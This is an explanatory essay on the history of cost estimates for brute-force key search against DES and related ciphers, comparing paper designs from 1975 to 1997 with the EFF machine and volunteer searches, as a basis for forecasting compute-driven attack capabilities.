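# Forecasting compute-driven attack capabilities: the record of brute-force search costs and what it says about AI

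## What exhaustive search is and how its cost is measured

Exhaustive search, or brute force, means finding a secret, such as an encryption key or a password, by trying every possible value until one fits. It requires enough computing but no insight into the system under attack, so its price follows the price of computing more closely than the price of almost any other attack does. Cryptographers have published estimates of that price since the 1970s, often with a year, a sum of money and a running time attached. Engineers later built some of the machines they described, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. This comparison is newly useful now that AI systems carry out attacks, because their success also tends to rise with the computing they are allowed.

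### Keys, bits and DES

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, and a reader needs the right key to unscramble it. The key is a string of bits, and the number of bits is the key length. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so adding one doubles the number of possible keys. A key of n bits therefore has 2^n possible values, and ten more bits multiply the number of keys by 1,024. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares the attacker to a burglar at a well-made combination lock who can't hear its inner workings and has to dial one combination after another.

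If every key is equally likely, the right one is as likely to be in the first half of the list as in the second, so the attacker tries half the keys on average. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so the average search covers about 550 billion and the worst case covers all of them. Some authors quote the average and others the worst case, and a comparison that mixes the two is off by a factor of two.

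Most of the early estimates concern the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed it, and the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued it in November 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified data. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, DES became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, especially in finance. Critics objected from the start that 56 bits were too few and that faster electronics would soon make a full search feasible.

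*Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records how Dennis Branstad of the Bureau described exhaustive search to a meeting of engineers in August 1976. The attacker holds one block of ordinary text and the same block in encrypted form. The machine encrypts the ordinary text under one key, compares the result with the encrypted block, and moves to the next key if the two differ. If they match, a test on another pair of blocks shows whether the key is the right one. The Bureau's own DES equipment needed 8 microseconds for an encryption, so trying every key on it would have taken about 17,000 years.

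### Why the work divides so well

Testing one key reveals nothing about any other, so a thousand machines can each search a thousandth of the keys without exchanging data until one succeeds. Branstad's n units therefore cut the time by a factor of n. Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, made the same point to the workshop about a machine that he and Martin Hellman had proposed. Each unit needed to communicate only with a supervising unit, so the machine did not become harder to control as it grew. Breakdowns also mattered little, because a failed unit spoils the search only if the right key is in its share.

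Few large computations can be divided among machines as easily as exhaustive search. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* mentions a puzzle called LCS35, whose designers made its steps sequential so that extra machines wouldn't help. They set the length of the calculation aiming for a solution in 2033, 35 years after they posed the puzzle. Other attacks fall between these extremes because their processors all need to read from one large shared memory. Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, proved that when n processors constantly read from n blocks of memory, the wiring between them grows as n^(3/2), so doubling such a machine multiplies its wiring by about 2.8. Exhaustive search avoids this extra wiring because it needs no shared memory.

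Doubling the hardware halves the time needed to find the key, so the cost per key stays the same. Blaze and colleagues calculated this for a 40-bit key, using 1995 prices for FPGAs, which are chips the buyer configures after purchase. The right-hand column shows the product of their figures.

| Price of the machine | Average time to find a 40-bit key | Price × time |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 hours | 2,000 dollar-hours |
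| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 2,000 dollar-hours |
| $300,000 | 24 seconds | 2,000 dollar-hours |
| $10 million | 0.7 seconds | about 1,900 dollar-hours |

The last row differs from the others only because of rounding. The calculation assumes that the price per chip doesn't depend on the size of the order. Blaze and colleagues considered this assumption conservative, since custom chips usually cost less each in large orders.

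### Dollar-hours per key

Multiplying a search machine's price by its average search time gives its cost in dollar-hours per key, which allows comparison between machines of different sizes. A lower figure means a cheaper search. Diffie and Hellman's proposed machine would have cost $20 million and found a DES key in 10 hours on average, which is 200 million dollar-hours. A machine of the same design at half the price would take 20 hours, giving the same figure. The measure therefore reflects the technology and the design, regardless of budget.

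Cryptographers use the same idea under other names. Wiener defined the "full cost" of an attack as the number of components multiplied by how long the attack ties them up. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, measured cost in dollar-days and converted a 1980 estimate for breaking DES (a $50 million device taking two days per key) to 100 million dollar-days. That is 2.4 billion dollar-hours, twelve times the figure for Diffie and Hellman's machine. Computing had become cheaper in the meantime, so the gap reflects wide disagreement among experts about the cost of the same attack.

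Many authors instead quote a price per key, which is the cost of the machine divided by the number of keys it will find in its working life. The result depends on the life they assume. Over five years of constant use, 200 million dollar-hours works out at about $4,600 a key, close to the $5,000 that Diffie gave the workshop. Clayton assumed the same machine would run for one year and find one key a day, and arrived at $50,000.

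Dollar-hours omit some costs, of which design matters most for small machines. Clayton listed $500,000 of design work for one 1993 paper design, on top of hardware that started at $100,000. Design would have been most of the cost of a single machine with $100,000 of hardware, but only about 5% of the cost of a $10 million version. Lenstra also left out this one-time cost, and said so.

Electricity is also missing. Diffie expected his machine to draw 400 kilowatts, while a subgroup of the 1976 workshop estimated that its own million-chip design would draw 3 megawatts, plus 9 more for cooling. The word "price" is ambiguous too, because it can mean the price of the chips alone or of a working machine. The subgroup's million chips would cost $50 million at $50 each, but circuit cards, testing and system development brought the total to $72 million.

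Each estimate is in the dollars of its own year. US consumer prices nearly tripled between 1976 and 1998, so comparing the estimates without adjusting for inflation understates how far the real cost fell.

Finally, the measure counts only the cost of the hours one search takes, which assumes the machine has other work the rest of the time. Hellman (1980) pointed out in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* that the cost per key is low only if the attacker has enough problems to keep the machine fully loaded. An attacker who buys a $20 million machine to find one key, and cannot resell the machine, pays $20 million for that key.

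This has little effect on comparisons across decades, where costs change by factors of hundreds or thousands, but it makes a twofold or threefold difference in cost between two designs almost meaningless.

### Turning Moore's law into bits

Nearly all forecasters used Moore's law to predict how quickly dollar-hours would fall. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The familiar figure of 18 months is a rough estimate that Dave House made while he worked at Intel. Moore said "I never said 18 months" in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

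Cryptographers kept the 18-month period of Moore's law but changed what doubles. Blaze and colleagues wrote that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months. Lenstra restated this as the cost of any fixed attack halving every 18 months.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, and 18 months of progress halves the cost of trying each one, so a key must grow by one bit every 18 months to stay equally expensive to find. Twenty years allows 13.3 halvings, which cut the cost of a search about ten-thousandfold. A key that has to last twenty years therefore needs about 13 more bits than one that only has to be secure today. Blaze and colleagues, advising on key lengths in 1996, rounded the 13.3 up to 14.

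Lenstra turned the rule into a formula. He took DES in 1982 as his benchmark of adequate commercial protection and gave the key length that offers the same protection in year y as

56 + 2(y − 1982)/3.

The formula gives 66 bits for 1997, and an 80-bit key lasts until 2018. He warned that only the growth rate and the approximate values deserved attention, and that using the formula much beyond 2050 would "stretch the imagination".

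The number of extra bits needed depends heavily on the doubling time. Moore's original doubling time of twelve months calls for 20 extra bits over twenty years, while his revised two years calls for only 10. That ten-bit difference changes the attacker's cost by a factor of about a thousand. A designer who doubts the forecast can add bits, because encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Someone forecasting when an attack will become affordable can't compensate for a wrong doubling time in this way.

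### Shortcuts, collisions and passwords

These calculations apply only if the attacker has no shortcut, meaning a mathematical method that needs far fewer steps than exhaustive search. Blaze and colleagues assumed there were none for the ciphers they studied, but acknowledged that cryptographers consider this assumption rash. Nobody can inspect a cipher and establish that it has no shortcut. The only evidence is that many capable people have looked for one and failed to find it.

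Public-key systems, in which one key encrypts and a different key decrypts, need keys ten or more times as long as those of ordinary ciphers, because all the known systems can be attacked by shortcuts. By Lenstra's comparison, a 1,024-bit key for RSA, the best-known public-key system, gives roughly the protection of an 80-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Shortcuts can also make an ordinary cipher weaker than its key length suggests. Triple DES, which encrypts each block three times, can use 168 bits of key, but Lenstra rated it at only 112 to 116 bits against the best known attack.

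Shortcuts are also much harder to forecast than prices. Lenstra suggested that Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling, because it shapes the steady improvements that keep it true, and he saw nothing comparable governing the rate of mathematical discovery. Cheaper chips lower the cost of attacking every system at once, whereas a new method usually breaks only one kind of system.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Finding an input that produces one particular fingerprint of L bits takes about 2^L attempts. Finding a collision, meaning any two different inputs with the same fingerprint, takes only about 1.25 × 2^(L/2) attempts. The searcher may match any input against any other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The same effect gives a group of 23 people an even chance of containing two who share a birthday.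 A 160-bit fingerprint therefore offers 80 bits of protection against collisions.

*Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) illustrates the danger with two contracts that have the same fingerprint, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The victim signs the $10 contract, and the signature is equally valid for the $10,000 one. For a hash function, a shortcut is any method that needs fewer attempts than these counts.

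Password guessing is exhaustive search for a weaker secret. Many services store a hash of each password, and a guesser who obtains a hash can run candidate passwords through the same function until one matches. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, equivalent to less than 38 bits, and people do not choose evenly among them.

### What makes a forecast checkable

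A forecast of search cost can be checked if it names a date, a budget and a search time, and a probability helps as well. For most of the machines its members sketched, the 1976 workshop gave a starting year, a finishing year, a cost, the time to try every key and a chance of success. It forecast that a set of twenty fast special-purpose processors could be ready in 1982 for $13.5 million and would try every DES key in three months, with a 60% chance of success. The million-chip machine would be ready in 1990 and take 19.8 hours, with a 10 to 20% chance. These times are for trying every key, so the average search takes half as long. The forecasts were also conditional on somebody paying for the work, so the absence of such a machine in 1990 would not have refuted them.

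Forecasts without a probability were more common. In a foreword to a book about DES search, Diffie (1998) described one that Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems made in 1981. By Diffie's account, Jueneman predicted that half a million dollars would buy a DES key every hour by 1985, and that $10 million would buy one every two seconds by 1995. In dollar-hours per key, that is a fall from 500,000 to about 5,600, a factor of 90 in ten years, or a halving roughly every 18 months. Because Jueneman gave no odds, a reader who knows the size of his error still can't judge how much it should have surprised him.

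The Bureau told its critics that DES was adequate against any practical attack for its expected life, with a review every five years. It did not say how much a practical attack could cost, so no later machine could prove the claim wrong. Hoffman and Schneier later made "practical" more specific. They said that an attack that costs trillions of dollars and takes decades is not practical, whereas one that takes a few weeks and costs a few thousand dollars could well be.

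## Paper designs for a DES search machine, 1975 to 1997

Between 1975 and 1997 cryptographers and engineers made more than a dozen estimates of the cost of a DES search machine, but none of them built the machine they described. Most of the estimates depended on a chip that did not exist yet, so each author had to assume its speed and price. Changing those assumptions often changed the estimated cost more than ten years of progress in electronics would have.

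### From $650 million to $20 million

The National Bureau of Standards published its proposed cipher on 17 March 1975. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled that he first guessed that a $650 million machine would break DES in a week. That is about 109 billion dollar-hours per key if a week was the average time to find a key, or about half as much if it was the time to try every key.

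He took the idea to Hellman, and within seven months the estimated price was $20 million. Smid and Branstad (1988), in *The Data Encryption Standard*, quote the letter that Hellman sent to the Bureau on 22 October 1975. Hellman thought the cipher "probably secure against commercial assault" but perhaps "extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization". His machine would have a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. It would try all 7.2 × 10^16 keys in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average, which gives the 200 million dollar-hours of the previous section.

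The cost estimate fell by a factor of between 270 and 550 from March to October 1975. Chips hardly changed in that time, so the whole drop came from Diffie and Hellman's work on the design. If chip costs halved every 18 months, cheaper chips alone would have taken at least twelve years to produce the same drop.

Bellovin (1993), answering a question on the Usenet group sci.crypt, explained how Diffie and Hellman arrived at their price. A million chips at $10 each cost $10 million, and they doubled that to cover power supplies, control circuits and the rest. They then assumed that the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, or by half every 18 months. On that assumption, the same machine would cost $200,000 ten years later, and each key would cost $50 instead of $5,000. That is a fall from 200 million to 2 million dollar-hours.

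According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), Diffie and Hellman thought that only organisations like the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, could afford the machine at first, but that DES would be totally insecure by 1990. They also argued that the key length was close to a threshold. Eight more bits would multiply the machine's $20 million cost by 256, to about $5 billion, and eight fewer would cut it to about $78,000.

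Nearly everything in this estimate rests on one chip that tests a key in a microsecond and costs $10.

### The August 1976 workshop

The Bureau responded with two workshops. The first, on 30 and 31 August 1976, was about whether anyone could build such a machine. About twenty people came from outside the Bureau. Most worked for computer and electronics companies, including Burroughs, Motorola, Collins Radio, Control Data, Sperry Rand and NCR. Others came from Bell Laboratories, NASA and the Army. Diffie attended without Hellman and handed out their paper. The attendance list in Meissner includes nobody from IBM, which had designed the cipher, or from the NSA, which had evaluated it for the Bureau.

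After a morning of talks, the participants split into two subgroups. Henry McDonald of Bell Laboratories led the one on machine designs, and Irving Wieselman of Dataproducts led the one on chip technology. They had less than a day to work before reporting back at eleven the next morning. McDonald's subgroup proposed six machine designs. The last column converts the subgroup's figures to dollar-hours, using half the time needed to try every key.

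| Machine | Start and finish | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success | Dollar-hours per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing STAR supercomputer, modified | 1976–1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | none given | 0.9–4.4 trillion |
| Future supercomputer, modified | 1981–1982 | $10–12 million | 5–12 years | 60–70% | 220–630 billion |
| 1,000 circuit cards of ordinary chips | 1977–1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% | 160 billion |
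| Twenty fast special-purpose processors | 1976–1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% | 15 billion |
| Superconducting circuits (Josephson junctions) | 1985–1990 | $50 million | 19.8 hours | 10% | 500 million |
| One million custom chips | 1983–1990 | $72 million | 19.8 hours | 10–20% | 710 million |

The participants gave better than even odds only to machines that would need months or years per key. Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study asked for confidence levels in the closing discussion, and the others supplied them on the spot. The odds are therefore the judgments of experienced engineers and are not based on calculation.

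The million-chip machine is essentially Diffie and Hellman's, with the same number of chips running at the same speed and a cost per key only 3.6 times as high. The main disagreement was over whether and when anyone could get the chips, and at what price.

#### The $10 chip

Wieselman's subgroup had figures from two manufacturers for a DES chip in the technology of the day. One version would take 40 microseconds to test a key and the other 160. Such a chip would cost $10 at a volume of a million a year for four years. A chip made by the silicon-on-sapphire process could test a key in one microsecond, but would cost $20 in a commercial grade and $50 to $100 in a high-reliability grade. Diffie and Hellman had in effect combined the price of the slow chip with the speed of the fast one. With 40-microsecond chips, their $20 million machine would need 400 hours to find a key, or 8 billion dollar-hours.

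Diffie replied that silicon-on-sapphire could reach the speed. He also said the Bureau's own equipment was a poor guide because it spent most of its time moving data in and out, and a search chip would do very little of that.

Durrell Hillis of Motorola doubted that manufacturers could supply the chips. He thought only RCA came close to being able to make so many sapphire chips within a year or two, and that even RCA was four or five years away. Rockwell was making two to three million calculator chips a month, so a million chips was not a large order in itself. But Hillis expected a search machine's chips to cost nearer $100 each than $10, and the participants thought a supplier would probably refuse a one-off order of that size. Bigelow asked whether a buyer could negotiate for five million chips, take the first million and disappear. Hillis thought this very unlikely, because a supplier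 would look carefully into who was placing the order.

The objection that chips would break down was weaker. Howard Wright of Collins Radio gave a failure rate of 0.3% per thousand hours for commercial chips, so a million of them would suffer about three permanent failures an hour, or 60 over a full 20-hour search. Jack Lynch of Burroughs warned that temporary faults were 20 to 30 times as common. Even if each temporary fault had disabled a chip for the whole search, the machine would have missed less than 0.2% of the keys.

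#### Evidence for an earlier date

The workshop's executive summary states that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not operate before 1990. Some of the participants' remarks suggest an earlier date.

Wieselman's subgroup forecast that by about 1986 a chip testing a key in half a microsecond would cost $10 in quantity, and it put 80% confidence on its figures. The chip would be twice as fast as the one Diffie and Hellman had assumed, at the same price. Adding their allowance for the rest of the machine gives about 100 million dollar-hours, although the subgroup cautioned that development and system costs would be extra. Chip size was not an obstacle either, since Diffie said the chip would need about 5,000 logic gates and Lynch projected that a single chip would hold 250,000 by 1981.

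McDonald made a similar extrapolation, starting from a machine of a thousand devices that would cost about $1 million in total and take nine years to try every key. The speed of chips for a given power was rising tenfold every four years, so in eight years a similar machine would need about a month. This implies about 400 million dollar-hours in 1984, which is less than the figure for the million-chip machine in his own subgroup's table and six years earlier. The executive summary reports the expected growth in gates per chip and the tenfold gain in speed for a given power, but omits the 1986 chip forecast and McDonald's extrapolation.

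Diffie also raised the possibility that somebody would build a huge parallel computer for legitimate purposes and then use it to break codes. He thought this unlikely within ten years but expected such a computer in less than twenty-five.

### IBM's $200 million

The second workshop, three weeks later, was about the mathematics of the cipher, but the argument over cost continued. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that Hellman asked why the Bureau had not consulted the IBM team in August, since he believed the team's estimates were well below the first workshop's. Alan Konheim of IBM confirmed that the company had made estimates, but said they left out the cost of development.

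Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work on the cipher, then gave his personal opinion that development and production would cost ten times Hellman's figure, or about $200 million. He thought the machine would find one key a day, could not be delivered before 1981, and would probably fail. He did not believe anyone would try to build it. A $200 million machine that finds one key a day uses 4.8 billion dollar-hours per key, 24 times Diffie and Hellman's estimate. Their method also gives $200 million if Hillis's $100 chip replaces the $10 one.

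Hellman also complained that the August forecasts seemed to ignore the tenfold fall in computing costs every five years. Bigelow answered that they had included it. The August machine did allow for some progress, because it depended on chips that nobody could yet buy in quantity. But applying the trend to Diffie and Hellman's 200 million dollar-hours gives about 300,000 dollar-hours by 1990, and the workshop's figure for that year was more than 2,000 times higher.

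Ruth Davis, who directed the Bureau's computing institute, told the same meeting that the August results came from the scenarios most favourable to an attacker. McDonald's projection for 1984 makes her claim hard to accept.

### Revisions and chip designs in the 1980s

The next two estimates moved in opposite directions. Schneier reports that in 1981 Diffie raised his own figures to $50 million and two days per key. Lenstra dated the same figures to 1980 and converted them to 2.4 billion dollar-hours, twelve times the 1977 paper's estimate. Also in 1981, Jueneman predicted 500,000 dollar-hours by 1985. Four years of Moore's law would account for a sixfold difference between the two estimates, leaving a factor of about 750 unexplained.

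Meanwhile, engineers were designing DES chips. Clayton describes one by Fairfield, Matusevich and Plany, presented in 1984, that could have tested about 74,000 keys a second. Its designers warned that many such chips, with a better layout and smaller circuits, might find a key in a month. According to Schneier, the fastest chips reached 256,000 encryptions a second in 1984 and 512,000 in 1987, still short of the million a second that Diffie and Hellman had assumed a decade earlier.

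Frank Hoornaert, Jo Goubert and Yvo Desmedt presented a design for a key-search chip at the same 1984 conference. It would test 1.13 million keys a second and cost $40. Clayton gives their projection as one key every two weeks from $1 million worth of chips, or about 340 million dollar-hours. If the rest of the machine cost as much again, as Diffie and Hellman had assumed, the total would be nearly 700 million dollar-hours, almost exactly the workshop's figure for its million-chip machine. In *Breaking One Million DES Keys*, written in the mid-1980s, Desmedt (1998) noted that critics had faulted the 1977 design for ignoring size and power consumption, and maintained that the new design had solved all the practical problems.

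His own proposal in that text reduced the cost per key by searching for many keys at once. Many letters contain the same phrases, such as "Yours Sincerely", so one machine could compare each trial encryption with a million intercepted messages. He estimated that a $3 million machine would find about a million keys in four weeks, or roughly 2,000 dollar-hours per key. Finding one particular key would still take the whole machine two weeks on average, or about a billion dollar-hours, so the low figure applies only to an attacker with a million suitable messages and a use for all of them.

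These designs had little influence on the Bureau. In 1988 Smid and Branstad, who worked there, wrote that breaking DES would cost tens of millions of dollars. Hoornaert and his colleagues had described a machine with $1 million of chips four years earlier.

### Wiener's design of 1993

Gilles Garon and Richard Outerbridge again asked whether DES was good enough for banks in *Cryptologia* in 1991. They estimated that a $1 million machine would find a key in an average of 9 days in 1995 and 43 hours in 2000, or about 220 million and 43 million dollar-hours. This is a fivefold fall in five years, half the rate that Diffie and Hellman had assumed. In January 1993 Bellovin agreed with their conclusion that DES was probably still useful for protecting individual sessions, though not for encrypting other keys. He did not think the forecast of a $50 key had held up, because he doubted that such sophisticated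 chips were so cheap even in large quantities.

Seven months later, Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) described a far cheaper design, a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. The paper included a detailed chip design and a parts list to support the price. The cost per key is the same at each machine size Wiener considered.

| Price of the machine | Average time to find a DES key | Dollar-hours per key |
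|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 35 hours | 3.5 million |
| $1 million | 3.5 hours | 3.5 million |
| $10 million | 21 minutes | 3.5 million |

The $1 million version held 57,600 chips at $10.50 each, so chips made up about 60% of the price. Each chip tested 50 million keys a second. Three people could develop the machine in ten months, for $500,000 on top of the hardware. Wiener expected one breakdown for every 270 keys found, which settled the earlier concern about reliability. Diffie later called this the most solid paper machine yet, and recalled Wiener remarking that a director at his company could have hidden the cost in an ordinary budget.

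Wiener's design was 60 times as fast as Garon and Outerbridge had estimated for 1995 and 12 times as fast as they had estimated for 2000. Faster chips cannot explain the gap, because Wiener used a manufacturing process that was already mature in 1993, while Garon and Outerbridge had allowed for two to seven more years of progress. If the cost of a search halves every 18 months, a 60-fold improvement would take about nine years.

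Most of the design's speed comes from two features. DES encrypts a block in sixteen rounds, and Wiener gave each round its own section of the chip, like stations on an assembly line. The chip works on sixteen keys at once and finishes one every clock tick, while a chip that works on one key at a time finishes one every sixteen ticks. The chip also needs almost no external communication, so it can run at full speed in a cheap package.

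Another design of the time shows how little clock speed mattered on its own. In 1992 Hans Eberle described a DES chip that ran at 250 megahertz, five times the rate of Wiener's. But it finished one key before starting the next, so it would have tested only about 15.6 million keys a second, a third as many as Wiener's, and it cost $300. A million dollars' worth of these chips would have taken 8 days per key, 55 times as long as Wiener's machine. Peter Wayner's proposal of the same year used general-purpose search hardware and would have needed 30 days per key on the same budget.

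The advance looks less sudden when measured from 1984. Wiener's figure is about a hundredth of Hoornaert's, and halving Hoornaert's every 18 months for nine years would reduce it by a factor of 64. Chips had improved throughout that period, but the designs behind the 1991 and 1992 estimates made poor use of them.

### The 1997 update and the estimates side by side

In *Efficient DES Key Search An Update* (1997), Wiener revised his figures without designing a new machine. Four copies of the old chip would now fit in the same area, and he assumed each would run at 75 megahertz instead of 50, making the chip six times as fast for the same price. Three doublings under Moore's law would have made it eight times as fast, and he warned that scaling up an old design was a poor substitute for the careful work behind the original. The $1 million machine would now take 35 minutes per key, or about 580,000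 dollar-hours.

He also tested two assumptions shared by all these designs, that the attacker knows some of the original text and that the owner doesn't change the key during the search. If the attacker could predict only one bit in each block, the average search would take about 2 hours instead of 35 minutes. Changing the key every five minutes would only double the attacker's expected time, because each five-minute search would have a 1 in 14 chance of success.

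The table below gives the main estimates in order. It treats a search time as an average wherever the author did not say.

| Estimate | Year it applies to | Budget | Search time | Dollar-hours per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie's first guess, 1975 | 1975 | $650 million | 1 week | 109 billion |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1975–77 | 1977 | $20 million | 10 hours | 200 million |
| Workshop, million chips, 1976 | 1990 | $72 million | 9.9 hours | 710 million |
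| Tuchman, 1976 | 1981 or later | $200 million | 1 day | 4.8 billion |
| Diffie, 1981 | 1981 | $50 million | 2 days | 2.4 billion |
| Jueneman, 1981 | 1985 | $500,000 | 1 hour | 500,000 |
| Jueneman, 1981 | 1995 | $10 million | 2 seconds | 5,600 |
| Hoornaert and colleagues, 1984 | 1984 | $1 million (chips only) | 2 weeks | 340 million |
| Garon and Outerbridge, 1991 | 1995 | $1 million | 9 days | 220 million |
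| Eberle, 1992 | 1992 | $1 million (chips only) | 8 days | 190 million |
| Wayner, 1992 | 1992 | $1 million | 30 days | 720 million |
| Wiener, 1993 | 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 3.5 million |
| Wiener, 1997 | 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes | 580,000 |

Apart from Jueneman's, the estimates made from late 1975 to 1992 show almost no downward trend. Diffie and Hellman estimated 200 million dollar-hours, and Eberle estimated 190 million sixteen years later. If the cost had halved every 18 months, it would have fallen about 1,600-fold. General prices more than doubled over those years, so the real cost fell, but only by a factor of two or three. Diffie and Hellman's estimate was low because it assumed a chip that nobody could yet make at that price, and by the time engineers could make one, they were counting costs that Diffie and Hellman had left out.

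The kind of chip also mattered as much as the year. Clayton reports that Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that $45,000 of hardware using programmable chips of about 1996 would yield one key a year. That is about 390 million dollar-hours, over a hundred times the figure for Wiener's custom chips three years earlier.

### Jueneman's figure for 1995

In his foreword, Diffie called Jueneman's prediction for 1995 "remarkably close" to an estimate made fifteen years later, but he did not name the estimate. The published figures for a $10 million machine are far apart. Jueneman's machine finds a key in two seconds. Wiener's 1993 design takes 21 minutes, 630 times as long, and his 1997 update takes 3.5 minutes, about 100 times as long. The 1996 report on key lengths, which Diffie co-wrote and which best fits the fifteen-year interval, estimated about six minutes for a custom-chip machine.

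The two-second figure is probably not a misprint. If the search cost fell tenfold every five years, Jueneman's 1985 estimate of 500,000 dollar-hours would drop to 5,000 by 1995, and a $10 million machine would then find a key in 1.8 seconds.

Wiener's 1997 figures closely match Jueneman's forecast for 1985. Jueneman expected that by then a half-million-dollar machine would find a key every hour, and on Wiener's figures a machine at that price finds one every 70 minutes. If Diffie meant this comparison, Jueneman was about right on the price but twelve years too early on the date.

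## Machines built and keys found, and how the estimates compare

While cryptographers were estimating the cost of machines nobody had built, other people began finding keys. From 1995 volunteers pooled ordinary computers to search for them, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine much like those the cryptographers had described. These searches have actual dates and running times, but actual prices are scarcer because the volunteers paid nothing for the computers they used.

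### Searches on borrowed computers

The earliest public searches targeted 40-bit keys, the longest that US export rules then allowed. In July 1995 Hal Finney challenged the cypherpunks mailing list, an internet forum for cryptography enthusiasts, to read a web session encrypted with a 40-bit key. Two groups found the key at almost the same time. By Clayton's account, one of them tried more than 99.6% of the keys, because it started with the upper half of the range and the key lay near the top of the lower half. The other tried just over half, which took 8 days.

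Finney posted another challenge in August, and about 200 people solved it in 31.8 hours after trying 47% of the keys. A further 22% had gone to volunteers who never reported a result.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security, the company behind the RSA cipher, opened a series of prize contests to find keys of several lengths. Peter Trei had suggested the contests a few months earlier. In *RSA's RC5-64 Secret Key Challenge has been solved* (2002), he recalled that he wanted to kill DES and put pressure on the export limits. Ian Goldberg found the 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, mostly on a cluster of computers at Berkeley. A group of about 1,200 machines organised from Zurich found it a few minutes later.

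Search speeds on 40-bit keys rose 33-fold in eighteen months, from 850,000 keys a second to about 28 million. Moore's law accounts for a doubling. The rest came mainly from using more computers, so the contest results mostly reflect how many machines people could gather and are very weak evidence of the price of a search.

A project called DESCHALL won the DES contest in June 1997. Curtin and Dolske (1998) described in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* how they and Rocke Verser ran it. A central server handed out blocks of keys, and volunteers' computers tested them in their idle time. The server was a slow PC on a 28.8-kilobit telephone-speed line, but it easily handled about 10,000 machines. Computers at more than 78,000 internet addresses took part, with a peak of about 14,000 addresses in one day. All were in the US or Canada, because the organisers feared breaking export rules.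 At its peak, the network tested just under 7 billion keys a second.

Wiener calculated that 21 of his updated search chips would match the whole effort. At the $10.50 per chip he had assumed in 1993, they would cost about $220.

A larger volunteer network, distributed.net, won the next DES contest on 23 February 1998. It was unlucky and had to try 88% of the keys. McNett (1998), in *The secret message is*, reported a 39-day search, although the start and end times he listed are a little over 40 days apart. He forecast that, without any growth, the network could try every key in the July contest in just under 29 days.

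### The EFF machine

A single machine won the July contest in 56 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, had started the project in 1997 because it believed officials were overstating the strength of DES. EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book on the machine, explains that the group first planned to use programmable chips. It switched to custom chips after meeting Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research, who knew engineers able to make them cheaply in batches of a few thousand. Fewer than ten people, all working part-time, built the machine in about eighteen months.

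The design had 1,536 chips, each testing 60 million keys a second, and an ordinary PC to supervise them. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a log of the contest. The search began at 9 a.m. on 13 July 1998 and ended at 5:03 p.m. on 15 July, when the machine had tested 24.8% of the keys at an average of 88.8 billion a second. At the end 37,050 search units were running, about a tenth fewer than the installed boards could hold. EFF reported that manufacturing defects could make this particular machine take up to three times as long on some problems.

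Finding the key in 56 hours was partly luck. EFF designed the machine to find a key in 4.5 days on average, and at the speed it reached in the contest the average would be 4.7 days. NIST made the same correction in January 1999, noting that the machine had tried only a quarter of the keys, so the average would be twice 56 hours (quoted in Young 1999, *NIST Credits Deep Crack*, a mailing-list post).

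The cost is less certain than the time. EFF budgeted $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. It put the final figure at "well under $250,000", and Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gave $220,000. None of these figures includes the work of the volunteers who wrote the control software. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, an account from the designers' side, describes most of the spending as one-time research and design, but design, integration and testing made up less than half of EFF's budget.

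At $250,000 and 4.5 days per key, the machine cost 27 million dollar-hours per key. Counting only materials, the figure is 14 million. The difference matters below because cost estimates for most paper designs excluded design work.

In January 1999 the EFF machine and distributed.net's volunteers worked together on the last DES contest. They found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, using nearly 100,000 PCs alongside the machine and testing 245 billion keys a second by the finish, according to EFF (1999). They were lucky again, because they found the key after trying only 22% of the keys. A typical search has to try half of them, which would have taken about 50 hours at their average speed.

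### The 64-bit search

Distributed.net's longest search was for a 64-bit key to RC5, another cipher in RSA's contests. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002) records that a PC in Tokyo returned the right key on 14 July 2002, but a fault in the server's scripts hid it until 12 August. RSA Laboratories announced the result on 26 September.

The official duration of 1,757 days seems to include the month before anyone noticed that the key had been found. *RC5-64 attack reaches 50% mark* (Trei, 2001) gives 1,331 days to mid-June 2001, so the search began in late October 1997 and day 1,757 fell in mid-August 2002. Finding the key therefore took about 1,730 days.

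The first half of the keys took those 1,331 days, and the next 35% took only 426. Faster computers and recruitment both contributed to the speed-up, but the published totals don't separate the two effects. Over the whole project, 331,252 people took part.

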